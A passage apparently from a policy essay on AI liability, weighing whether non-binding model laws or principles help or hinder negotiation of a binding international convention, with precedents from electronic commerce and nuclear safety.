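The argument for starting with soft rules is that countries can test the clauses before a convention binds them. Court cases would show whether a definition of harm works, and insurers would learn what claims cost. Negotiators could then copy the wording that worked. A model law also gives victims some protection while governments negotiate a convention, which could take decades.

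The opposing argument is that soft rules reduce the pressure to negotiate payment, as a framework treaty without a liability protocol would. Companies can cite them as evidence that a treaty is unnecessary. Countries may also be reluctant to give up their own versions of a model law. If C's law had a misuse defence and D's didn't, local companies or victims' groups in each country would defend its version when treaty talks began.

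The history of electronic commerce supports both arguments. Nine years after the 1996 model law, the UN produced a convention on electronic communications in international contracts, so the model law did not prevent a treaty. But according to UNCITRAL's table, far fewer states have joined the convention than have copied the model law, perhaps because many felt their own legislation was enough. The non-binding nuclear safety standards of 1957 became treaty rules only after Chernobyl.

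Principles seem to carry the greatest risk of replacing a treaty on AI liability, because a government commits to almost nothing by endorsing them. A model law is less likely to satisfy C and D, because it leaves them without a shared fund or any claim on A's courts. Its drafters could publish it as the first part of a draft convention, with the articles on contributions and enforcement already written and only the amounts left blank. Countries could enact the first part immediately and would know exactly what remained to negotiate.
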